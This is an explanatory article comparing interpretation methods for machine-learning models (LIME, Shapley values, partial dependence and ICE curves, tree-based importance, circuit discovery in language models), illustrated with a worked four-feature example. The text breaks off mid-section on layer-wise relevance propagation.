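# Families of interpretation methods for machine learning and how they complement one another

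## What interpretation methods are for

Interpretation methods are procedures for finding out what a trained machine-learning model does and why. Engineers use them to find faults in a model, scientists to discover patterns in the data it was trained on, and organisations to justify decisions based on its output. The field that develops them is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI. It has produced many methods, and two sound ones often give different answers about the same model. It is therefore unclear whether a person who uses several methods understands the model better than a person who uses one.

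### Models, predictions and loss

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output, called a prediction even when it doesn't concern the future. The description consists of features, which are input variables such as a person's income or one word of a text. In supervised learning, the most common setting, the builder starts with a data set of cases and their correct answers. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are close to those answers. A loss function measures how close each prediction is to the correct answer by assigning the pair a penalty, and training searches for parameters that make the average penalty small.

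Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through an example with real data on students in Portuguese schools. An imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to predict each student's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, from the student's grade in Portuguese. She fits a straight line:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 · (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

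Here 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. For a student with 15 in Portuguese, the line predicts a mathematics grade of about 12.35. If that student earned 14 in mathematics, the squared error, a common loss function, is (14 − 12.35)², or about 2.7. On students whom Laura kept out of the training data, the line's squared error averages 16.0, so a typical miss is about four grade points. She then trains a small neural network on all the available features, including age and parents' education, and the average squared error falls to 8.9.

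Laura's network predicts more accurately than the line, but she understands it less. Both numbers in the line have a plain meaning: 10.46 is the predicted grade of a student who is average in Portuguese, and 0.77 is how much the prediction rises for each extra point. The network has three layers of weights, and a large weight in one of them may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

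A low error on held-out cases also does not prove that a model has learned anything sensible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages. When they explained one of its predictions, the most influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set, which the accuracy figure could not reveal because the held-out messages came from the same data set and shared the quirk.

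*Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) broadly defines an interpretation method as a function that takes the trained model, some settings and a set of data, and returns an explanation. The explanation may be a single number, such as one feature's importance; a curve showing how the prediction changes as a feature varies; a few altered data points; or a simpler model that stands in for the original. A common form is the attribution, a list with one number per feature, measuring how much that feature contributed to one prediction.

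### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Instead of training the network, Laura could have avoided her difficulty by using a model that is interpretable by design. This means restricting the learning algorithm to short formulas, small decision trees or brief lists of if-then rules. The alternative is to let the algorithm find whatever model predicts best and then apply an interpretation method to it. This is called post-hoc interpretation.

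Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for post-hoc explanations in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," but a deep network cannot serve as its own explanation because nobody can follow it. People therefore need a simpler "explanation model" that approximates the network. Because an approximation can be wrong, someone has to check its faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A three-line formula doesn't need this check because it is its own explanation and so is faithful by definition.

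That favours readable models for some uses, but they have problems of their own. As Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) acknowledge in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a linear regression with hundreds of features and complicated interaction terms is hard to understand, and so is a deep decision tree. Several models may also predict about equally well yet support different interpretations, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. It is then unclear which model's coefficients to believe.

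The two approaches overlap. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* gives the example of explaining one prediction of a linear regression by multiplying each feature value by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data. This looks like reading the model directly, but the results are also Shapley values, the attributions on which Lundberg and Lee build their general post-hoc method.

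Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, would say that even the network was already explainable, because a more complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. For them, interpretation means turning one explanation into another that a person can follow more easily. This view is useful because it reminds us that the conversion usually leaves something out, and that different methods leave out different things.

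### The questions people bring

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The doctor will want to know why it made this prediction for this patient. Ribeiro and colleagues use this case to illustrate their method, LIME. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with her own judgement.

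A hospital deciding whether to buy the model instead needs to know what the model relies on overall. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data would score well in testing but be useless in the clinic. To catch this fault, the hospital has to learn that predictions depend on the ID number across the patient population.

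People subject to a decision often care most about what would have changed it. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) shows that this question is much narrower than a plain "why". Asking why a person received a certain prediction concerns, in principle, the entire history that led to it, including the data and the training. Someone refused a loan may only want to know which inputs close to their own would have been approved. A counterfactual explanation answers that question, and it can leave out nearly everything about how the model behaves on inputs far from the applicant's.

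Researchers who build or audit neural networks also ask which internal part is responsible for an output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a technique that shows which patterns in an image excite a given feature map, a group of units inside an image-recognition network. The same paper reports an experiment in which parts of the input image were covered to see which regions the classification depended on. The first procedure describes a component inside the network, while the second describes how the output responds to the scene.

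We can't answer all of these questions with a single number. Sneezing may count heavily towards one patient's flu prediction but matter little across all the hospital's patients. Even for that one patient, removing it may not change the prediction if the other symptoms are enough for the same diagnosis. None of this shows which parts of the network produce the prediction.

Lundberg and Lee come close to showing that each attribution question has one correct answer. They proved that only one attribution meets three conditions: the contributions and a base value add up to the prediction; an absent feature receives zero; and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing, its attribution does not fall. But the proof assumes a value function, a rule that defines the model's output when only some of the features are present. Most models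 cannot run with features missing, so the attribution is unique only after someone chooses what replaces them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves this choice open and that the choice affects the result.

### The model and the world

Another confusion is over whether an explanation is about the model or the thing it models. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish model audit from scientific inference. An auditor wants to understand the model, either to debug it or to check it against legal and ethical norms, and starts from suspicion. A scientist wants to learn about the thing being modelled and must start with some trust in the model, which earlier audits should have justified. Räz describes the same difference as understanding of a model and understanding with a model.

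The two aims require using the same network differently. An auditor may reasonably test it on a combination of features that no student has ever had, since the network will still return a prediction. Such cases don't help Laura, who wants to know how mathematics grades relate to Portuguese grades among actual students. For each Portuguese grade, she should average the network's predictions over the students with that grade, keeping their other features as they occur. When Freiesleben and colleagues do this, the predicted mathematics grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17. Outside that range the confidence bands are wide, and more data might narrow them.

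What a model can reveal about the world also depends on its loss function. A model that perfectly minimises expected squared error predicts the average outcome for cases with the given features, while one that perfectly minimises expected absolute error predicts the median. Either way, the model captures only associations. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from wet ground. Wet ground is a good predictor because it carries information about today's weather. An interpretation method that reports the model's reliance on it is correct, but wetting the ground would not cause rain.

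### Origins

The methods come from several communities that paid each other limited attention. Variance-based sensitivity analysis, which divides the variation in a function's output among its inputs, developed among researchers studying complex systems in engineering and environmental science. Scholbeck and colleagues trace its mathematical basis to work by Hoeffding in 1948 and complain that machine learning later redeveloped parts of it without full credit. Sobol's *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990) proved a theorem on splitting a function into parts that involve one variable, two variables and so on, and proposed a way to estimate sensitivities by random sampling. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) described a predictor made of many decision trees that vote, called it "impenetrable" to simple interpretation, and measured each variable's importance by shuffling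 its values and recording the rise in error. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, used derivatives to map which pixels of an image most affect a network's score for a class, and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique in 2010. LIME (2016) fits a simple model around a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) adapted the Shapley value from game theory and brought six existing methods under one definition.

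### A model small enough to check by hand

Anyone who evaluates these methods on a real network runs into an awkward fact, which Molnar and colleagues state plainly: nobody knows what the correct explanation looks like. A formula short enough to read removes much of the difficulty. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use one with four features to show how explanations come to disagree:

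f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4

X1 follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. X2 and X3 are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. X4 follows a normal distribution with mean equal to X3 and variance 1. The features are otherwise independent. When X1 = 1, X2 = 1, X3 = 1 and X4 = 2, the prediction is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8.

Some methods measure the model's error, so they need an outcome for it to predict. The outcome here is Y = f + ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of all four features. The average squared error of f is then exactly 1, and no model using these features can do better. A strange result from an interpretation method therefore cannot be due to a badly trained model.

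Even this short formula has two difficulties that also occur in large models. One is that X1 and X2 interact, so the effect of each depends on the value of the other. In the case above, raising X1 from 1 to 2 lifts the prediction from 8 to 11. If X2 is −1 instead, the same change lowers the prediction from 2 to −1. The sentence "a higher X1 raises the output" is therefore true for only half the population, and a method that reports one number for X1 has to deal with that somehow.

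The other difficulty is that X3 and X4 are correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.71. When X4 is 2, X3 is +1 with a probability of about 98%. The pair X3 = −1 and X4 = 2 is rare, since X4 is then three standard deviations above its mean for X3 = −1. A method that changes only one of these features will produce many such improbable pairs. This doesn't harm the predictions here, because the formula holds everywhere, but a trained network may have had no data in that region, and its output there could be almost anything.

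Because X3 and X4 are correlated, the effect of X4 in the model also differs from its association with Y in the data. Raising X4 by one unit in the formula, with the other features fixed, raises the prediction by 2. A straight line fitted to Y using X4 alone has a slope of 2.5, because cases with a high X4 tend to have X3 = +1 too. An auditor of the formula should report 2, while a scientist who wants to know how Y differs between cases with low and high X4 should report 2.5.

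## Local and global interpretation

A local method explains one prediction, or the model's behaviour close to one input. A global method describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. The two explanations can differ even when both are correct, because a model may use the same feature in opposite ways for different inputs. In the running example, the effect of X1 changes sign depending on X2.

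### From one input to every input

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define a local question as one about a model f and a single input x, and a global question as one about f alone, whose answer must hold for every possible input.

The distinction between local and global interpretation applies to sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values are enough to determine a prediction. A set S is a local sufficient reason for x if fixing the features in S at their values in x keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. S is a global sufficient reason if it is a local sufficient reason for every x.

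Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. For an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, income alone is a sufficient reason. For an applicant with both, each feature is a sufficient reason on its own. Neither feature alone is a global sufficient reason, because the outcome depends on the guarantor for someone with a low income and on income for someone without a guarantor. The global sufficient reason is therefore the pair. Bassan and her co-authors show more generally that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, while a single input can have exponentially many minimal local ones.

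The two levels are also formally linked. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can flip the prediction for a given input. Bassan and colleagues proved that the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input, so in principle a complete collection of local contrastive reasons determines the global one. For example, if an applicant with neither a high income nor a guarantor could gain approval by acquiring either one, each is a contrastive reason and the global set must include both.

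Whether a single prediction is easier to explain than a whole model depends on the type of model. It is easier for linear classifiers, where a fast algorithm can find the smallest local sufficient reason, but the global version of the problem is coNP-complete and so almost certainly has no fast algorithm. For decision trees, the global problem has a fast algorithm and the local one is NP-complete. Neural networks are also harder to explain locally than globally in this sense.

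Most popular global methods do not explain a model's output for every input. *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2022) calls a method global when it quantifies the model's average behaviour, which may not match its behaviour in any individual case. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega claim in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) that anyone who can interpret a model globally can also explain a single prediction. This is true if the global interpretation holds for every input, but not if it only describes an average.

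An interpretation can also cover a group or region of inputs, which is more than one input but less than the whole population. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, count interpretations of a subset of inputs as local, such as finding the biomarkers that matter for a subgroup of similar patients. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, call such interpretations regional. They show a model of bicycle rentals in which the hour of the day has different effects on working days and days off, so a single curve for all days represents neither well. Local and global are therefore better understood as the ends of a range. A wider explanation covers more cases, but it can also be wrong about more of them.

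### LIME: a linear fit around one input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, belongs near the local end. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe everywhere may still be simple close to one input, just as a short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
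2. Make many altered copies by switching off random parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user sets. Distant copies therefore count for little.
5. Fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs, using at most K of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

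The fit in the last step minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its pattern of ones and zeros for parts that are on and off, π(z) is its weight, f is the model and g is the linear formula.

We can do this by hand for the running example at x = (1, −1, 1, 2), where f = −3 + 1 + 4 = 2. We switch a feature off by replacing it with its average, which is 0 for all four features. (X2 and X3 never equal 0 in the data, but the formula is still defined there.) The output for a pattern z′ is then −3·z1·z2 + z3 + 4·z4. Four features have only 16 on-off patterns, so we can use each once instead of drawing a random sample. Let D² be the number of features switched off.

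The fitted coefficients for X3 and X4 are 1 and 4, whatever the width. The coefficient for X1, and likewise for X2, is

−3 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

The fitted coefficient of X1 is −1.5 when σ is very large and all patterns count equally. It is −2.19 when σ = 1 and approaches −3 as σ shrinks. It depends on the width because switching off X1 removes the −3 only if X2 is still on, and a narrow kernel gives most of the weight to patterns in which X2 is on. The model does not determine which width is right. The fitted formula is also only approximate at the input itself, where it gives 2.22 instead of 2 when σ = 1.

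Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose relevant features they knew. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten features for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the relevant features of simple models, but weaker evidence that it does so for complicated ones, which may be highly nonlinear even close to the input. The parts chosen for the explanation can also be unsuitable. For example, a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Ribeiro and his co-authors suggest measuring how well the linear formula fits the altered copies and reporting that figure with the explanation.

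### Shapley values: dividing up one prediction

Shapley values answer a different question: how should we divide the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features? Begin with the average prediction, as if we knew nothing about the case. Then reveal the feature values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known. Because the credit depends on the order, repeat this for every possible order and take the average. With d features, the result for feature i is

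φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The factorial fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe the two usual choices of v. The marginal version fixes the known features at their values in x and draws the others from the population without regard to the known ones. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the known values. The two versions give the same results when the features are independent, but different results for X3 and X4, which are correlated. Practitioners mostly use the marginal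 version because conditional distributions are hard to sample from. All the Shapley values below are marginal.

To explain the prediction at x = (1, −1, 1, 2), we start from the average prediction, 0. If we learn X1 = 1 before X2, the expected prediction remains 0, because X2 is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If we already know that X2 = −1, learning X1 = 1 moves the expected prediction from 0 to −3. X1 comes before X2 in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is ½·0 + ½·(−3) = −1.5. The same reasoning gives −1.5 for X2. X3 adds 1 and X4 adds 4 in every order. The four values, (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 4), sum to 2, the prediction minus the average of 0.

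Raising X1 from 1 to 2 lowers the prediction by 3, so X1's Shapley value of −1.5 is not a slope. The Shapley values of X1 and X2 both change from −1.5 to −3, even though X2 stays the same, because the method splits their joint effect equally between them. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but the values don't show how the prediction would change if someone changed a feature.

The equal-weight version of LIME gave the same four numbers, which is not entirely a coincidence. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values also solve a weighted linear fit over on-off patterns. For a pattern with k of M features switched on, the weight is

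(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of patterns with k features on. With four features, this is 0.25 when one or three are on and 0.125 when two are. It is infinite when none or all are on, which forces the fitted formula to match both the average prediction and the actual one. LIME's weights decline steadily with distance from x, but these are as large for patterns with one feature left as for patterns with one feature removed. Shapley values are therefore local because they explain a single prediction, yet they depend on the model's behaviour far from that input.

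### Partial dependence and the curves behind it

Partial dependence is a global method that Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To find the partial dependence of X1 at the value 2, set X1 to 2 in every case in the data, leave the other features as they are, run the model on all the altered cases and average the predictions. Doing this for a range of values gives a curve:

PD₁(t) = (1/n) · Σ f(t, the other features of case i)

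In the running example, the average prediction with X1 set to t is 3t times the average of X2, plus the average of X3 + 2·X4. Both averages are 0, so the curve is a flat line at 0. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the model ignores X1.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the separate curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one of its features varies. For our x the curve is 5 − 3t. The line has slope −3 for every case with X2 = −1 and slope +3 for every case with X2 = +1. The partial dependence curve is the average of all these lines. Their slopes cancel, so the average is flat even though X1 affects the prediction in every case.

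The same thing happens with trained models. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the effect of one feature had a slope of −5 or +5, depending on the sign of another, and trained a model made of many small decision trees on them. The partial dependence curve was almost flat, while the individual curves rose or fell in nearly straight lines. In a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston census tracts, the age of the homes made little difference on average. Colouring the individual curves by the number of rooms showed that the predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts with larger homes and fall in tracts with smaller ones.

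The colouring was necessary because ICE curves show that an interaction exists without showing which feature is responsible. Herbinger and colleagues note that a plot with several complicated interactions can be hard to read even in colour. One alternative is to vary two features at once. The joint partial dependence of X1 and X2 is 3·X1·X2, which recovers the missing term exactly, but an analyst has to choose that pair, and a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. Another alternative is to average within regions, drawing one curve for cases with X2 = +1 and another for cases with X2 = −1. Each curve then has the right slope for every case it covers.

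Marginal Shapley values avoid the cancellation because they include the joint partial dependence of several features. The value function v(S) is the partial dependence of the features in S, evaluated at x. It is a misleading 0 for X1 alone but −3 for X1 and X2 together, and the Shapley formula uses both values.

### Building a global account from local ones

If averaging the curves loses the effect of X1, we might instead build a global account from the Shapley values, usually by averaging their absolute values. With the signs kept, the positive and negative values for X1 cancel and average to 0. In the running example, the Shapley value of X1 is 1.5·X1·X2 and the mean absolute value of X1 is about 0.80, so the mean absolute Shapley value is about 1.20. The same calculation gives 1.20 for X2, 1.00 for X3 and 2.33 for X4.

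The table compares these figures with the local results at x = (1, −1, 1, 2).

| Method | Scope | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with σ = 1 | one input | −2.19 | −2.19 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley values | one input | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Slope of the ICE curve | one input | −3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Slope of partial dependence | population | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | population | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.33 |

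The last row shows that X1 is relevant after all, and even ranks it above X3. But that row alone does not show whether X1 raises or lowers predictions, or that its effect depends on X2.

A single average also combines the size of an effect with the number of people it affects. A feature that adds 10 to the prediction for one person in a hundred has the same mean absolute effect as one that adds 0.1 for everybody. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, recommend plotting a dot for every person instead. They did this for a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 Americans, using a fast exact algorithm for tree-based models. Many medical measurements had a low average importance but a very large effect on a few people, always raising their predicted risk. A ranking by averages would have put these measurements near the bottom, where a doctor might overlook them.

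A single Shapley value combines what a feature does alone with what it does jointly, so some information is lost even before any averaging. Lundberg and colleagues therefore also compute a matrix for each prediction, with main effects on the diagonal and interactions elsewhere. At our x, the diagonal would be 0, 0, 1 and 4, and the two entries for the pair X1 and X2 would each be −1.5, so the whole effect of X1 comes from its combination with X2. The drawback is length, since a model with 79 features, like the mortality model, has 3,081 pairs.

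Local results can also reveal a fault that is hidden in an overall measure. Lundberg and his co-authors trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, and divided its error on each procedure among the features. Partway through the later data, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but plotting the error attributed to one of those rooms over time clearly showed when the swap began.

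Many scientists use mean absolute Shapley values to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee and her co-authors show that this can lead to discarding a feature that the function depends on. They constructed a function of two features on data that form a ring. The function depends on both features, but the Shapley value of one of them is exactly 0 at every point of the ring. This is possible because the marginal version of Shapley values combines feature values from different cases, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. The researchers chose the function's values there so that the feature's contributions cancelled.

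Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that if a feature's Shapley value is 0 for every combination of values that the features can take separately, including combinations absent from the data, the function does not depend on that feature. The running example allows every such combination, so a zero there would be reliable. For other data, they recommend shuffling each column independently before computing and averaging the values, and they prove that a small average then justifies removing the feature. However, this average also covers many cases that could never occur. The ring was constructed deliberately, so it proves that the usual practice is unsafe but does not show how often it fails.

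We can also choose a few local explanations to read in full instead of averaging them all. SP-LIME, a method from Ribeiro and his co-authors, explains every case in a data set and scores each feature by how much it contributes across the explanations. It then repeatedly picks the case whose explanation adds new features with the highest total score. In one experiment, people without machine-learning training compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with a version trained after the researchers removed many such words. The original scored higher on the newsgroup test data, 94.0% against 88.6%, but lower on newly collected web pages about the same two subjects, 57.3% against 69.0%. Participants saw explanations of a few messages and were generally good at identifying the classifier that did better on the web pages. They did considerably better when SP-LIME chose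 the messages than when the messages were chosen at random.

A handful of examples keeps the detail that an average discards, but it doesn't show how common each pattern is. The examples are also chosen only to cover features, so two cases that use the same features in opposite ways can look redundant. In the running example, one explanation that mentions X1 would count as covering X1, and the reader might never see a case where X1's effect has the opposite sign.

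Clustering local explanations preserves more of their variety than averaging them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) produced a heatmap for each image showing how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction. They then grouped similar heatmaps automatically and examined each group. Averaging the heatmaps is of little use because it hides the different features behind the predictions. Ships might be recognisable by their sails, bow or wheelhouse, but the average heatmap for ships highlights only the centre of the picture.

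Clustering the heatmaps for one classifier's horse images produced four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted a source tag, a small piece of text on about a fifth of the horse photographs, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse images greatly weakened the prediction, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. Clustering also showed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the images, a shortcut the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

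The clusters only suggested possible shortcuts. Similar heatmaps show that a classifier relies on similar places in the images, but a person still has to work out what is there and whether it is a legitimate clue. Removing and inserting the tag provided the evidence that it caused the predictions. A shortcut that affects very few images might never form a visible cluster.

### The same problem inside language models

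Averaging causes similar trouble for researchers who study the internal parts of language models. They often look for a circuit, a small set of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. A common procedure estimates how much the model's answer depends on each connection in each example, averages these estimates over all examples, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. To test the circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. This faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit.

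Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked what happens when the examples don't all rely on the same mechanism. They took pairs of different tasks, such as adding two numbers and recalling which object is in a given box. For each pair they extracted one circuit from each task and one from an equal mixture, always keeping 5% of the connections. These are the faithfulness scores for that pair in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024:

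| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. The mixed circuit scores well on both, and its connections suggest that it contains more than one mechanism, though a researcher who had only this circuit could easily conclude that a single mechanism does both jobs. Of its connections, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Across all the task pairs, models and scoring methods tested, 88 to 99% of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to at least one of the two single-task circuits.

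In partial dependence, averaging cancels opposite slopes, so the effect of X1 disappears from the plot. Here, averaging merges the two circuits, so the result contains all the important parts but does not show which ones the model uses for which examples. A high faithfulness score cannot reveal this mistake, because it measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the examples, not whether the model uses it in the same way for all of them.

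A single task may contain as much variety as an artificial mix of addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues made different versions of four tasks, for example by changing the wording or the number of items, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. Each version's circuit also worked on the other version in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on both versions, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In the remaining 7 pairs, neither circuit worked on the other version. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first of eight objects scored 0.93 on that version but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

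Their proposed solution, which resembles the clustering of heatmaps, is to group examples by their connection scores and then extract a separate circuit from each group. When they mixed different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. The method also largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method has been most useful so far where the mechanisms differ most.

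## Model-agnostic and model-specific methods

LIME, partial dependence and marginal Shapley values run a model on chosen inputs and use only the outputs. They are model-agnostic, so they work the same way on a decision tree, a neural network or a spreadsheet formula. A model-specific method also uses the model's gradients, structure or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output). *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes model-specific methods as generally more precise and model-agnostic ones as more widely applicable. The extra precision concerns the model's inner workings, and model-specific methods can give different answers about two models that return the same output for every input.

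### Three levels of access

Methods that need only a model's outputs require the least access. An auditor can use them on a model that runs on a supplier's server, without seeing any of its code.

The next level is access to gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. For a neural network, software can compute the derivatives for all features in a single backward pass. An auditor who can see only the outputs could approximate them by changing each feature slightly in turn and rerunning the model. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, this would take 150,529 runs, including one on the original image. Gradients are of little use for decision trees, whose output stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps.

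With full access, an analyst can read the model's parameters and structure, record its activations, and change them during a run. This level includes the other two, so the analyst can still use model-agnostic methods.

### One function, two networks

The running example contains the term 3·X1·X2, and a network can compute it in more than one way. Network A has a unit that multiplies X1 by X2, and it triples the result. Network B has no such unit. It has one unit that squares X1 + X2 and another that squares X1 − X2, and it combines them:

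3·X1·X2 = ¾·(X1 + X2)² − ¾·(X1 − X2)²

Both networks then add X3 + 2·X4. At x = (1, −1, 1, 2), the product in network A is −1, which becomes −3. The squares in network B are 0 and 4, which also give −3. Both networks return 2, and their outputs match on every other input too.

LIME, Shapley values and ICE curves therefore give the same results for networks A and B on every input, apart from differences due to random sampling. The derivatives of the output with respect to the features are also the same. Computing these derivatives quickly requires access to the network's internals, but they describe only the function that A and B share.

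### Importance from the splits of a tree

An analyst with full access can read the coefficients of a straight line such as Laura's, or follow a small decision tree from its first split to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A forest of 500 trees is too large to read this way, so analysts often summarize it with split-based importance. When an algorithm grows a tree, it chooses the split that most reduces the squared error. A feature's importance is the total reduction from all the splits that use it, with each split weighted by the number of cases it divides. These figures are a by-product of training, so they take almost no extra computation.

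They can also be arbitrary. Suppose a tree for the running example may use only two splits: whether X3 is +1 or −1, and whether X4 is above or below 0. Using both gives four leaves, and the tree's prediction in each is the average of f over the cases that reach it:

| | X4 above 0 | X4 below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X3 = +1 | 3.58 | −0.05 |
| X3 = −1 | 0.05 | −3.58 |

The algorithm can produce these four leaves by splitting on either X3 or X4 first. Splitting on X4 first lowers the average squared error by 9.10, and then splitting on X3 lowers it by another 1.66. In the opposite order, the reductions are 9.00 for X3 and 1.75 for X4. The two trees return the same prediction for every input, but in each tree the feature split first appears about five times as important as the other. The choice of first split is nearly a tie, so a slightly different training sample could reverse it. A random forest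 reduces some of this arbitrariness by averaging over many trees.

### Shapley values computed from trees

A Shapley value depends only on a value function v(S), which an analyst can estimate from a model's outputs alone. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set S of features. The mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues studied has 79 features, and so about 6 × 10²³ sets. Model-agnostic software usually samples some of the sets and approximates the Shapley value.

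TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues used, computes exact Shapley values from the structure of the tree. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the few features along the path to it, so the algorithm can handle each leaf separately and ignore all other features. It saves more work by keeping one running total for all feature sets of the same size, because the Shapley formula gives them the same weight. The number of steps is roughly proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that product is 400,000. The algorithm does not work for neural networks, because their output does not break up into short paths like these.

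This version of TreeSHAP needs no data beyond what the tree stores. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. For a case with X3 = +1 and X4 = 2, both trees predict 3.58. In the tree that splits on X3 first, knowing only X3 gives an expected prediction of 3, the average in that branch. Knowing only X4 gives (3.58 + 0.05)/2, or about 1.81. The Shapley value of X3 is therefore ½·3 + ½·(3.58 − 1.81), or about 2.38.

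Another version replaces unknown features with values from a background data set, and its cost grows with the size of that set. It returns marginal Shapley values. The two versions compare as follows:

| Tree | Background-data version: X3, X4 | Stored-counts version: X3, X4 |
|---|---|---|
| Splits on X3 first | 1.76, 1.81 | 2.38, 1.19 |
| Splits on X4 first | 1.76, 1.81 | 1.16, 2.41 |

Marginal Shapley values are model-agnostic, even when a tree-specific algorithm computes them. Shapley values computed from the counts stored in a tree depend on both the function the tree computes and how the tree is built. Both versions are called SHAP values, so anyone who reports them for a forest should say which one they used.

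### Relevance passed backwards through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs the weights and activations of a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to make the heatmaps that exposed the source tag on horse photographs. LRP treats the network's output as an amount of relevance to share out. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum:

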